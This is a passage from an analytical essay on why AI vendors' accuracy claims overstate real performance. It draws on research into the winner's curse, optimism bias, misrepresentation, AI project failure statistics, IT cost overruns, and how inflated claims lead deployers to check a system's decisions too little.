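The error would run in the same direction with other numbers. The winner claims at least as high an accuracy as the truly best vendor does, and its true accuracy is no higher. It therefore overstates its accuracy by at least as much as the best vendor does. If the tests are unbiased, the best vendor's error averages zero, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more.

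The winning claim is overstated most when the vendors are equally good. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives figures for three options whose true values differ. If three vendors are really 75%, 80% and 85% accurate and their tests have the same 5-point error, the winning claim is about 2.7 points too high on average. (The original paper gave less than half that because of an error in its simulation.) The buyer picks the best vendor only 73% of the time. Otherwise, a better product loses because its test came out too low or a rival's came out too high. If the vendors are ten points apart, the overstatement falls to about one point and the buyer chooses correctly 92% of the time.

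The effect is also weaker when vendors share the same errors. If five vendors build on the same model and quote the same benchmark, their claims will probably be wrong in the same direction, so picking the highest one adds little further error. The buyer may still be no better off, because a benchmark that is too easy inflates every claim, and the buyer can't detect this by comparing vendors.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on public AI leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on each sample, and worked out how much of the leader's score came from luck in the choice of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries had tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction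 lowered their score to 78.3%.

An error of 0.9 points matters on that benchmark, where the top score rose 13 times in 2025 and seven of the rises were smaller than the error. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading tier because the data could not reliably separate them. A vendor that advertises "the number one model" on such a list may be quoting the table correctly and still have no real lead. Private tests don't solve this problem, because any finite set of tasks favours some models by chance.

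A buyer's own pilot covers a limited number of tasks too. If a product's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 50 cases has a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, so a buyer who pilots five products and picks the highest scorer will tend to overestimate its accuracy. The simplest remedy is to test that product again on new cases.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, explains how a buyer can discount a vendor's claim by combining it with what the buyer believed beforehand. Suppose a buyer expects products of this kind to be about 80% accurate, give or take 5 points, and the vendor's test has the same margin of error. The two estimates deserve equal weight, so if the vendor claims 88%, the buyer should expect 84%. Ben-Haim objects that buyers may have no good source for the prior belief. This is a fair point about new AI products, which have short records, but a rough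 discount is probably better than none.

A vendor that wins a contract by claiming higher accuracy than nine rivals has reason to doubt its own test and rerun it before the client reassigns any staff.

### What happened on 785,326 small jobs

Jørgensen's largest test of these ideas uses records from vWorker, an online marketplace where clients posted software projects and developers bid on them. The data cover 785,326 projects and about 4.8 million bids from 2001 to 2012. Jørgensen excluded projects with a single bidder, because they involve no choice, and projects under $100. This left 111,487 projects. A project counted as a failure if the client rated it 3 or lower out of 10, or if it was cancelled after a dispute.

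When developers had equally good records, projects whose clients chose a bid 25% below the average had 9% higher odds of failure. Since 28% of the analysed projects failed, this corresponds to a failure rate of roughly 30% instead of 28%. The effect is small, but 32% of clients chose a bid at least that far below average.

Clients who cared most about price also tended to hire developers with slightly worse records, and this mattered more. Jørgensen found a failure rate of 22% for projects whose developers had the record typical of those hired by the least price-conscious clients, and 30% for projects whose developers had the record typical of those hired by the most price-conscious.

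The difference is much bigger between jobs with one bidder, of which 7% failed, and jobs with several, of which 28% failed. We can't attribute all of that difference to the lack of competition, because the client had already worked with the developer in 76% of the single-bidder jobs, against 11% of the others, and people rehire those who did well. Jørgensen also gives 28% as the failure rate of the analysed sample, which leaves out the smallest jobs, and those fail less often. The two rates may therefore not be comparable.

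The jobs in the study were also tiny, with a median price of $50 and a maximum of $30,000, so nobody should infer a failure rate for bank software from them. The relationships still held when Jørgensen looked only at the largest 10% of projects. Clients who choose on price may be worse at running projects, but allowing for each client's earlier failures barely changed the results. Finally, the study measures price, which a buyer can see in a bid, whereas a claimed accuracy is uncertain. I expect the curse to be at least as strong for accuracy, but these data can't show it.

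### Optimism and misrepresentation

Selection can produce overclaims even from unbiased estimates, but sellers' estimates are often biased before any buyer sees them. Optimism bias is the tendency to make overly favourable estimates, judgements and predictions. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of research, reports that technical staff such as developers estimated web development tasks more optimistically than managers did, so asking engineers does not guarantee a realistic estimate.

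*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) traces much of this optimism to the "inside view", in which people planning a project focus on its particular steps and neglect how similar projects have gone. It cites an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% finished late.

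Forecasts of a factory's output resemble capability claims. The RAND Corporation studied 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by firms such as 3M and Texaco. The plants cost more than twice the initial estimates, and a year after start-up about half of them produced less than 75% of their planned output. These firms had experienced engineers, and because they were planning for themselves, they had little reason to fool a customer.

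Buyers can make the optimism worse. Jørgensen (2007) argues in *How to Get a Low Price on Your Next Software Development Project* that clients are far more responsible for it than most people believe, because they announce unrealistic prices or tempt bidders with future work. A client who opens a meeting by saying it needs 95% accuracy may encourage the same optimism in an AI vendor.

Some sellers do overpromise knowingly. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) defines strategic misrepresentation as the tendency to distort information deliberately and systematically for strategic purposes, such as competing for scarce funds, and calls it lying. The best-known argument for its importance is in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), where Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl examined 258 transport projects and found that 86% cost more than the estimate used to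 decide whether to build. They argued that honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and that planners should learn from them, yet the estimates had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, but conceded that they had not finally proved it.

The winner's curse undermines the first part of that argument. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, show that honest forecasts will look biased whenever decision-makers use them to choose projects, because projects whose forecasts happen to be too favorable are more likely to be chosen. They simulated this with 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments, adding random errors to the costs and benefits and selecting the 100 that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects overran their costs by about 15% on average,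 and at 50% the overrun was about 30%. Selection can also explain why the estimates never improved, since the bias lasts as long as people choose projects using uncertain forecasts.

Their result doesn't show that the planners were honest. Martin Wachs, whose research Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl build on, interviewed planners, engineers and economists who said they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. A buyer can't tell which explanation is right from an overrun alone, but can from testimony or internal messages, as in Presto's case.

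Flyvbjerg's later work with Garbuio and Lovallo treats delusion and deception as complementary explanations, as does the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018). According to the report, deliberate misrepresentation should be a stronger explanation where political and organisational pressure is high. In an AI company, a salesperson about to miss a quarterly target would be more likely to misrepresent deliberately than an engineer estimating a test score. This matters to a buyer because a larger test will reduce an honest error but won't stop someone determined to lie.

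A seller can overpromise without outright lying by presenting the best case as the expected case. When Eurotunnel raised money for the Channel tunnel in 1987, its prospectus called a 10% allowance for unforeseen costs reasonable, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. The World Bank calls this kind of estimating the "Everything-Goes-According-to-Plan" principle. An AI vendor does the same when it quotes the accuracy its system reaches with clean data, trained users and working integrations to a client that has none of them.

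### Keeping quiet and carrying on

An overclaim can survive long after the sale because the people who discover the problem don't report it. In *The Reluctance to Report Bad News on Troubled Software Projects* (2003), H. Jeff Smith and Mark Keil describe the steps an employee goes through before reporting a problem. The employee must decide that someone should report it, accept that the job is theirs, and be willing to do it. A tester who sees an AI agent failing can stop at any of these steps, perhaps assuming that the integrator already knows or that the next model will fix it.

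An honest claim can also become dishonest when the staff responsible for the product see it fail and say nothing, because the sales team may go on repeating the claim. Speaking up may not be enough to correct it. A Presto executive objected internally in January 2023, but the company did not disclose the fuller facts until late that year.

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In the classic experiment, reported in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students divided a research budget between a company's divisions. When the first choice of division did badly, students who had made that choice themselves gave the division more money than students who had inherited it. Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors for *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), and the answers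 suggested that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree. That figure rests on the auditors' judgement, and some of those projects may have been worth continuing.

Sellers have a reason to overpromise at the start, because a client that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its software around a product will find it hard to stop using it. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo describe how Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, relied on the same effect with the Sydney Opera House. He publicised a low budget and told officials to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". The building cost 102 million Australian dollars against a budget of 7 million.

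Sellers can also get drawn into escalation they never planned. A vendor whose pilot has disappointed may sincerely promise that three more months of tuning will fix it, and the client's manager has a strong reason to agree, having chosen the vendor.

### Honest sellers among exaggerators

Exaggeration can also spread because sellers gain less and less from being accurate. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so no sensible buyer will pay $1,000. The same happens at every lower price, and the market collapses even though both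 sides could have gained from every sale.

AI vendors face a milder version of this problem. If half of them quote their true accuracy and half add ten points, a buyer who can't tell them apart might reasonably subtract five points from every claim. An honest vendor's 80% system then looks 75% accurate, while an exaggerator's identical system looks 85% accurate. The honest vendor loses the sale unless it starts exaggerating too or finds a way to prove its figure.

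Jørgensen describes the same pressure in software contracting. Firms with relevant experience bid 60% more on average than firms without it, probably because they understood how hard the work was. Clients who couldn't judge competence saw only a higher price. The evidence is mixed, though, since developers' bids did not correlate with their records in the much larger vWorker data.

The lemons argument is weaker where buyers can test before they pay, as they can with many AI products. Akerlof also pointed to guarantees and brand names as ways for good sellers to stand out. The argument is stronger for an integrator's work, which doesn't exist until the client has bought it.

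### Does reputation keep sellers honest?

Sellers who overpromise risk losing business, because buyers who feel misled won't come back and will tell others. Some evidence suggests this restrains sellers. Jørgensen notes that the wish for further projects from the same client can keep providers from cutting corners. The 7% failure rate among single-bidder jobs fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that clients went back to developers they already knew were good.

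Reputation discourages overpromising only if buyers notice that a claim was wrong. The developers in METR's first trial, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, could have written positive reviews in good faith. Ratings on vWorker were not very informative either, since 72% of projects received the top score.

Overpromising also goes unpunished if buyers don't mind it. In the insurer experiment by Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, false boasting about AI did the company almost no harm. On a seven-point scale of attitudes, the false boaster scored 2.44 and the truthful one 2.49, a difference well within chance. Participants were no less willing to renew with the false boaster and felt no more betrayed. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people have come to expect companies to boast about AI.

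This is a reason not to rely on public anger, but business buyers have more at stake. The false claim in the experiment was about whether the company used AI, and the participants' cover would have been equally disappointing either way. A company that cut its support team because a vendor promised 90% accuracy can measure what it lost, and I expect it would react much more strongly.

Even then the penalty may arrive too late to change the seller's behaviour. Jørgensen (2007) observes that developers' ethics restrain them less when their firm is trying to avoid a loss, and a firm that won a fixed-price contract by underestimating the work is in that position. It may care about its reputation and still save money on testing, where the client is least likely to notice. Reputation probably restrains subscription vendors most, because their customers can check the results every month and cancel.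 It is a weak restraint on a start-up that needs its first contract to survive, or a contractor on a single large project. Those sellers can still be fined, but only if a regulator takes up the case.

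## What project failure means and how often AI projects fail

If sellers often overpromise, many AI projects should disappoint their buyers, and published failure rates seem to support this. The two most quoted rates are 80% and 95%, but rates in other surveys are as low as 18%. They differ this much mainly because their producers define failure differently.

Suppose a hospital pays an integrator to install an AI system that drafts discharge letters. The project could fail in several ways. It could cost more or take longer than the integrator estimated, or the hospital could cancel it before staff use it. The system could also go into daily use and bring no measurable benefit, or it could harm someone, for instance by putting the wrong dose in a letter.

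A project can fail in one of these ways and do well in the others. A system may arrive on time and under budget but get doses wrong, or arrive a year late and then save the hospital money for the next ten years. Researchers mostly count overruns, cancellations and missing gains. Harm is harder to count because it may happen long after the project team has left, and because it depends on how much people trust a system that seems to work.

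### Missing an estimate

If two integrators deliver the same system for $1.3 million, but one had estimated $1 million and the other $1.4 million, the first project failed by the usual definition and the second succeeded. An overrun is measured against what the seller promised, so a seller can cause one by working badly or by promising too much. If clients keep choosing bids that are too low, their projects will keep "failing" even when the engineers are excellent.

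The overrun may still harm the client, who might have turned down the project if the estimate had been $1.3 million instead of $1 million. But the overrun alone doesn't show whether the engineering or the estimate was at fault.

The most famous failure rates in IT don't depend on whether anybody found the software useful. They come from the Standish Group, a research firm that has published its CHAOS reports on software projects since 1994. The first report classed 16% of projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as outright failures. According to *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures* (Eveleens, 2009), a successful project finished on time and on budget, with every feature in the original specification. A challenged project produced working software but was late, over budget and short of features. Standish's outright failure rate rose to 40% in 1996 and was 18% by 2004,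 when it put success at 29%.

Eveleens, then a doctoral student in Amsterdam, applied Standish's definition of success to the records of real organisations, and the one with by far the worst forecasts had the highest success rate. It had 867 projects and a success rate of 67%, but its cost forecasts were typically off by 233%. It judged projects by whether they stayed within budget, so people added large safety margins. Another organisation, with 140 projects, forecast well, with a typical error of 12% and no tendency to guess too high or too low. Its success rate was 59%, and only 35% once Eveleens also counted forecasts of functionality. A third organisation's forecasts of the duration of its 121 projects were typically off by 21%, but they were nearly always too optimistic, and its success rate was 5.8%.

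Competent teams with unbiased estimates can still have a low success rate if success means meeting the budget, the deadline and the full feature list. If forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high, about half of all projects will exceed their budgets. Suppose a project also has an even chance of finishing on time and an even chance of delivering every feature. If the three outcomes were independent, only one project in eight, or 12.5%, would count as a success, not far below Standish's 16%. They aren't independent, since late projects usually cost more, so the real figure would be higher.

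*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), the published version of this research by Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, covers 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 projects worth hundreds of millions of euros in total. Eveleens and Verhoef concluded that Standish's figures did not reflect the reality of these cases at all. They also argued that Standish's averages are meaningless because they combine figures from organisations whose forecasts had unknown biases. Their own data come from case studies, so they can't provide a better success rate for the industry.

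Standish also reported in 1994 that software projects overran their budgets by 189% on average, which would turn a $1 million estimate into a bill of $2.89 million. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *How large are software cost overruns*, found this much higher than the results of similar surveys. They suspected that Standish's selection of projects was strongly biased towards failures, and concluded that 189% was probably much too high for typical projects of the 1990s. By then researchers, consultants and government advisers were quoting it regularly. A consultant who uses the number to sell help with project management is overclaiming about how far projects typically exceed their budgets.

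### The one project in ten that doubles

In a much larger set of records, the typical project looks less troubling and the worst projects look more so. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. Firms supplied about half of the data, and US federal agencies released the rest in response to freedom of information requests. The data include both estimated and final costs for 4,677 projects.

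The median project cost what its owners had estimated, and overruns and underruns were about equally common. On average, though, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a small group had very large overruns.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that costs above twice the estimate follow a power law, a fat-tailed pattern in which very large values become rarer only slowly. The fitted exponent is 2.3. For projects that cost at least double, this gives a simple rule:

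share that cost at least *x* times the estimate = (*x* / 2)^−1.3

The exponent in this formula is 1.3 because the 2.3 describes how common each exact cost is, and adding up all the costs beyond a point lowers the exponent by one. Of the 4,677 projects, 495 (10.6%) more than doubled in cost, so the rule can also be expressed as a share of all finished projects.

| Final cost, as a multiple of the estimate | Share of projects that at least doubled | Share of all finished projects |
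|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 100% | 10.6% |
| 5 or more | 30% | 3.2% |
| 10 or more | 12% | 1.3% |
| 20 or more | 5% | 0.5% |

Among projects whose costs at least doubled, half cost less than about 3.4 times their estimates, but the average is 2 × 1.3 / 0.3, or about 8.7 times. If one project in ten averages 8.7, the other nine must average almost exactly 1 to give the overall figure of 1.8. So nearly all the average overrun comes from the one project in ten whose cost at least doubles.

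The average of 8.7 comes from the fitted curve and depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 2.5 would make it 6, and 2.2 would make it 12. At 2 or below there is no finite average, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found exponents below 2 when they fitted only the most extreme part of the tail. Projects that cost more than ten times the estimate were somewhat more common than the curve predicts, so 12% may be a little low.

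Budgets in the sample typically included a contingency of no more than 15%. That is more than enough for the median project but far too little for one whose cost doubles. A company that starts ten such projects has about a two in three chance that at least one will double, if the projects are independent. A doubled budget isn't always a disaster, because the project may be small. The biggest overrun in the data, relative to its budget, was on a job that went from $1,500 to $425,000, which most firms would survive. But the tail of extreme overruns looked similar for small, medium and large projects, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention that Kmart and Auto Windscreens went bankrupt partly because they mishandled large IT projects.

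The paper reports that 26.5% of the observations, 495 projects, lie in the tail. That percentage is a share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget, not of the whole sample, as *Author's clarification* (2023) explains. An adviser who told a client that a quarter of IT projects double their budgets would overstate the risk by a factor of two and a half.

The true risk is probably higher than 10.6%. The researchers left out cancelled projects, which usually had serious problems, and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share records. Firms that track their costs carefully and are willing to show them to academics probably run their projects better than most.

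Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from dependencies between the parts of a system, which let a problem in one part spread to others. They simulated projects with 300 components, gave one component an overrun, and passed the same overrun on to every component connected to it. The totals followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5. This is only modest support, because the simulated tail began at almost 29 times the budget, while the tail in the real data began at twice the budget. Still, the explanation is plausible for AI agents. An agent that reads a customer database, changes orders and issues refunds depends on at least three other systems, and an integrator who estimates the work from a demonstration hasn't seen any of them.

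These projects all finished before generative AI, so we can't calculate a failure rate for AI projects from them. The size of overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years of data, which is some reason to expect the same pattern in AI projects.

### Where "more than 80%" came from

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, the American research organisation RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. The causes RAND identified include leaders who are unprepared for the time and cost of cleaning their organisation's data, too little investment in infrastructure, and technology that isn't mature enough for the job. Such interviews are a good way to learn about causes, but they can't produce a failure rate because the researchers didn't count projects. Even so, people often credit RAND with the finding that more than 80%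 of AI projects fail.

The 80% failure rate for AI projects comes from other research that RAND cited, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* correctly reports. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presents it as RAND's own result. ITPro puts the rate at "as many as 80%", an upper limit, and calls it twice the rate of other technology projects. Tom's Hardware puts it at "over 80%", a lower limit, and calls it twice the rate of technology startups without AI. Neither article makes clear whether a failed project was late, cancelled or merely unprofitable.

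### The 95% that moved the stock market

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of generative AI pilots were achieving rapid revenue growth and that most of the others had stalled. Its source was *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops ways for AI agents to work together over the internet. The claim that "95% of AI pilots fail" spread worldwide and, according to Wiblin (2026), contributed to a fall in American technology shares.

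Fortune described the research as 150 interviews, a survey of 350 employees, and an analysis of 300 public deployments. The report gives smaller numbers. Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, tried to trace the 95% figure and found that NANDA had interviewed 52 executives and collected 153 survey responses at conferences. Wiblin reports the same figures.

Zava could not reconstruct the headline from the report. NANDA's researchers found that only about 5% of custom AI tools for businesses reached production, meaning regular use in real work. In the summary, they asserted that about 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return. The first figure measures deployment and the second measures financial return, so neither is the share of pilots that failed.

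According to Wiblin, 60% of all the organisations surveyed had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production. The 80% that had never run a pilot had nothing that could fail. Among those that had, about a quarter succeeded.

The sample is too small to say much more. Wiblin infers that the percentages come from the 52 interviews, which would make 5% two or three companies and 20% about ten. If three out of ten succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) adds that the chart does not explain its sample sizes or how its groups relate to each other. This is also a problem for Wiblin's figure, which assumes that the 5% is part of the 20%. Wiblin also overstates the result in saying that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", because the figures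 count organisations, not applications, and a gain in productivity was enough to count as success.

NANDA used a strict test for success. By Wiblin's account, a tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and the researchers defined neither word. RAND advises leaders, before starting an AI project, to commit each team to a problem for at least a year, so a company that followed this advice could be on schedule and still count as a failure. Six months is also a short time for a new system to affect a company's accounts.

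Critics have also pointed to the researchers' interests. The report recommends agentic AI frameworks as the solution and names NANDA's own among the best paths forward. Wiblin says all four authors were developing or selling such technology, and that the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) also raised NANDA's incentive, but saw no sign that the group had skewed its results. arnon.dk's *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide" report is misleading* reasonably objects that the report's approach would count a two-week technical experiment as a failure. Its author may have an interest too, as an employee of a company that sells to AI businesses.

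The 95% figure has been useful both to people who think AI is worthless and to people who sell help with it. The first group can use it to undersell every AI product at once, and a buyer who believes it may turn down a system that would have worked. Integrators can use the same figure to frighten clients into buying their services.

### Abandoned projects

Companies' own reports of what they cancelled give firmer numbers, though it is easy to confuse percentages of companies with percentages of projects. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. It also reports that the average company scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, the small trials that test whether an idea can work.

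Neither figure is the share of AI projects that fail. Suppose one company runs two trials and keeps both, and another runs 20 and scraps 18. The average scrap rate per company is 45%, but 82% of all trials (18 of 22) were scrapped. If instead the first company had scrapped both of its trials and the second had kept all 20, the average would be 50%, but only 9% of all trials would have been scrapped.

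S&P Global surveyed 1,006 people in October and November 2024 and asked them what percentage of its trials their organisation had abandoned, to the best of their knowledge. So the 46% is an average of employees' estimates, some of them probably rough. The figures describe projects that companies built on models from 2024 or earlier. S&P Global thinks pressure to deliver quickly explains much of the rise.

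The same survey can make generative AI look successful or disappointing, depending on whether we count some positive impact or only a strong one. Among companies using generative AI, 76% reported some positive impact on revenue growth and 74% on managing costs, but 46% said it had not had a strong positive impact on any of seven business objectives.

Newer surveys still report very different figures. In November, *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. The share of firms can be high even when very few projects end badly. If every firm ran ten projects and each had a 7% chance of being dropped, 52% of firms would drop at least one. In June, *AI Rollback* (ANI, 2026) reported a CambrianEdge.ai finding that 18% of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives after quality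 failures and trouble with adoption.

The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) draws on a poll of more than 3,000 executives by the consultancy Deloitte. A poll of executives can't directly measure the share of pilots that reach production, because one executive may run a single pilot and another a hundred. Anyone quoting the 25% should first check the question Deloitte asked.

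Gartner's best-known number about AI agents is its June 2025 forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The announcement gives no method for the forecast. It mentions a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents (19% said significantly and 42% said conservatively), but those answers don't show how many projects the organisations will cancel.

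If Gartner is right, agentic projects won't be doing unusually badly, since the average company in S&P Global's survey was already scrapping 46% of its AI trials. Many of the projects in the forecast had probably not started when Gartner made it. According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (2026), only 17% of organisations have deployed agents, and more than 60% expect to do so within two years. Although the forecast has a date and a threshold, checking it at the end of 2027 will require deciding what counts as an agentic project and whether a company that replaced one agent with another has cancelled anything.

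Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors are genuine has a similar weakness. If there were 3,000 vendors, Gartner would be accusing about 96% of them of mislabelling their products, yet it published neither a list nor a test that a vendor could take. Relabelling is common enough that the estimate may be roughly right, but a buyer can't use it to judge any particular vendor.

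### No measurable gain

The best recent evidence on gains is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. In the survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% traced at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant.

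Company-wide profit is too coarse a measure for the 37% to imply a failure rate of 63%. If an AI system saves $200,000 a year at a firm with $100 million in operating profit, it raises that profit by 0.2%. Few managers could distinguish such a small gain from other changes, even though the project may have paid for itself many times over. Effects are easier to see in one department, and 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there.

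McKinsey's respondents were much more positive about their own work, and 80% said that AI had made them more productive. In the same summer, over 80% of the organisations CambrianEdge surveyed reported no meaningful improvement in productivity. They may have been judging a whole workplace, whereas McKinsey asked people about themselves, and METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own productivity. CambrianEdge also concluded that companies need to redesign how staff and AI collaborate, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it works in that business.

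The flat 37% still deserves some weight. Over the same year the share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44% and the models improved greatly, so one might have expected more firms to notice a profit. Higher running costs may be part of the reason, since a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left running costs out of their data, so an AI project could finish on budget by their measure and then cost more to run than it saves.

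McKinsey's survey also shows deployers overestimating what AI will change. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. This year 39% expect a reduction. Better models may make that forecast more accurate, but a vendor who quotes it as evidence of what its product can do is citing an expectation.

### When cancelling is the right result

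A cancelled pilot counts as a loss in most of these figures, but the money is often well spent, because companies run pilots to learn something new.

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI product will work on its cases. A full rollout costs $1 million and brings in $2.5 million if the product works, and nothing if it doesn't. If the firm rolls it out immediately, it loses $250,000 on average. If it first spends $50,000 on a pilot that reliably shows whether the product works, and goes ahead only when it does, it gains $400,000 on average. The firm would cancel 70% of such pilots, and it makes money because cancelling them avoids rollouts that would fail. Real pilots are less reliable than this, so the firm would sometimes drop a good product or keep a bad one, but it would still do much better than a firm that skipped the pilot.

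A company that tests five rival products to buy one will cancel 80% of its pilots, even if all five products work. A pilot that exposes a vendor's overclaim before the client reassigns any staff saves the client far more than it costs.

Some cancellations are failures because the firm never decided what it wanted to learn from the project, and unclear goals seem to be a common reason for stopping. S&P Global found that companies with lower abandonment rates considered more factors when choosing projects than companies with higher rates (4.9 on average against 4.2), and were more likely to consider whether they had the data (54% against 42%). Those companies probably avoided some pilots that were never going to work.

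A low cancellation rate can also be a bad sign, because a pilot that people are afraid to stop isn't counted as a failure. By Standish's definition it would be "challenged", or it might count as a success if its budget had been padded enough.

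## How an overstated claim raises the risk of a deployment

An overclaim can do more damage in a project that continues than in one that is cancelled. Deployers decide how closely to monitor a system partly based on the error rate they expect, so a claim that understates errors can lead them to monitor it too little. Surveys of failed projects mostly count cancellations and missing profits, so they may not capture this harm.

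Suppose a vendor tells an insurer that its system handles 99% of insurance claims correctly. The insurer expects one error in every hundred and uses that figure to decide how many of the system's decisions its staff will check, how many experienced handlers to keep, and who takes over when the system breaks down. Those choices determine how many errors staff catch before a customer gets the wrong payment. If the true error rate is much higher than 1%, the system makes more mistakes than the insurer planned for, and too few people are checking for them.

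### When a check pays for itself

Checking a decision is worthwhile when:

error rate × cost of an error > cost of a check

Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 insurance claims a year, an error costs $100 and a check costs $5. Checking saves money if the error rate is above 5%, because errors then cost more than $5 on average per unchecked insurance claim.

| Error rate | Errors a year | Cost if nobody checks | Cost of checking everything |
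|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (promised) | 1,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 5% (break-even) | 5,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 8.6% (true) | 8,600 | $860,000 | $500,000 |

If the promised rate were accurate, the insurer would be right to skip the checks and expect to lose $100,000. At the true rate, skipping them loses $860,000, which is $360,000 more than checking everything would have cost. The extra loss is $30,000 a month until somebody notices.

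An overclaim changes the decision only if the promised and true error rates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If the vendor had promised a 1% error rate and the true rate was 4%, the insurer would lose four times what it budgeted, but it would still be right not to check. An underclaim can also be expensive if the two rates fall on opposite sides of that point. An insurer that expected an 8.6% error rate from a system whose true rate was 1% would spend $500,000 on checks to prevent $100,000 of errors.

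A promise of no errors is the most dangerous, because it makes checking look pointless however much an error costs. If each error cost $1 million, a buyer who expected a 1% error rate would still check everything, but one who expected no errors would check nothing. Sellers have come close to this promise with weapon scanners, legal citations and cars.

The table assumes that checkers catch every error. If they catch only some, the insurer has to multiply the left side of the rule by the share they catch. At 8.6%, checking everything is worth the cost only if the checkers catch at least 58% of the errors. People often do worse when the system's answer is already in front of them. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice had errors planted in half of the cases scored 73%, and those whose advice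 had no planted errors scored 85%.

The insurer may not need to check every case, either. Suppose a fifth of its cases, perhaps those with handwritten forms, contain four-fifths of the errors. The error rate is then about 34% in that group and 2% in the rest, so checking saves money only in the first group. Those checks cost $100,000 and the remaining errors cost $172,000, for a total of $272,000.

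The insurer could also have tested the vendor's promise for only $2,500 by checking 500 randomly chosen cases. It would expect to find about 5 errors at a 1% error rate and about 43 at 8.6%, a difference too large to put down to chance.

### How a stated accuracy changes what people do

The rule describes a deployer that calculates, but experiments show that ordinary users also rely more on a system when they are given a higher accuracy figure for it, even if it performs the same.

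*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three randomised experiments with 3,793 people in total. In the first, 1,994 people read about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction they saw a model's answer and could change their own. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy, and told others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same model predictions, so only the stated accuracy could explain a difference between the groups.

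People who saw a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer, on top of a flat $1.50, made no detectable difference. But the stated accuracy explained only about 6% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it, and people differ a great deal in how readily they defer to a machine.

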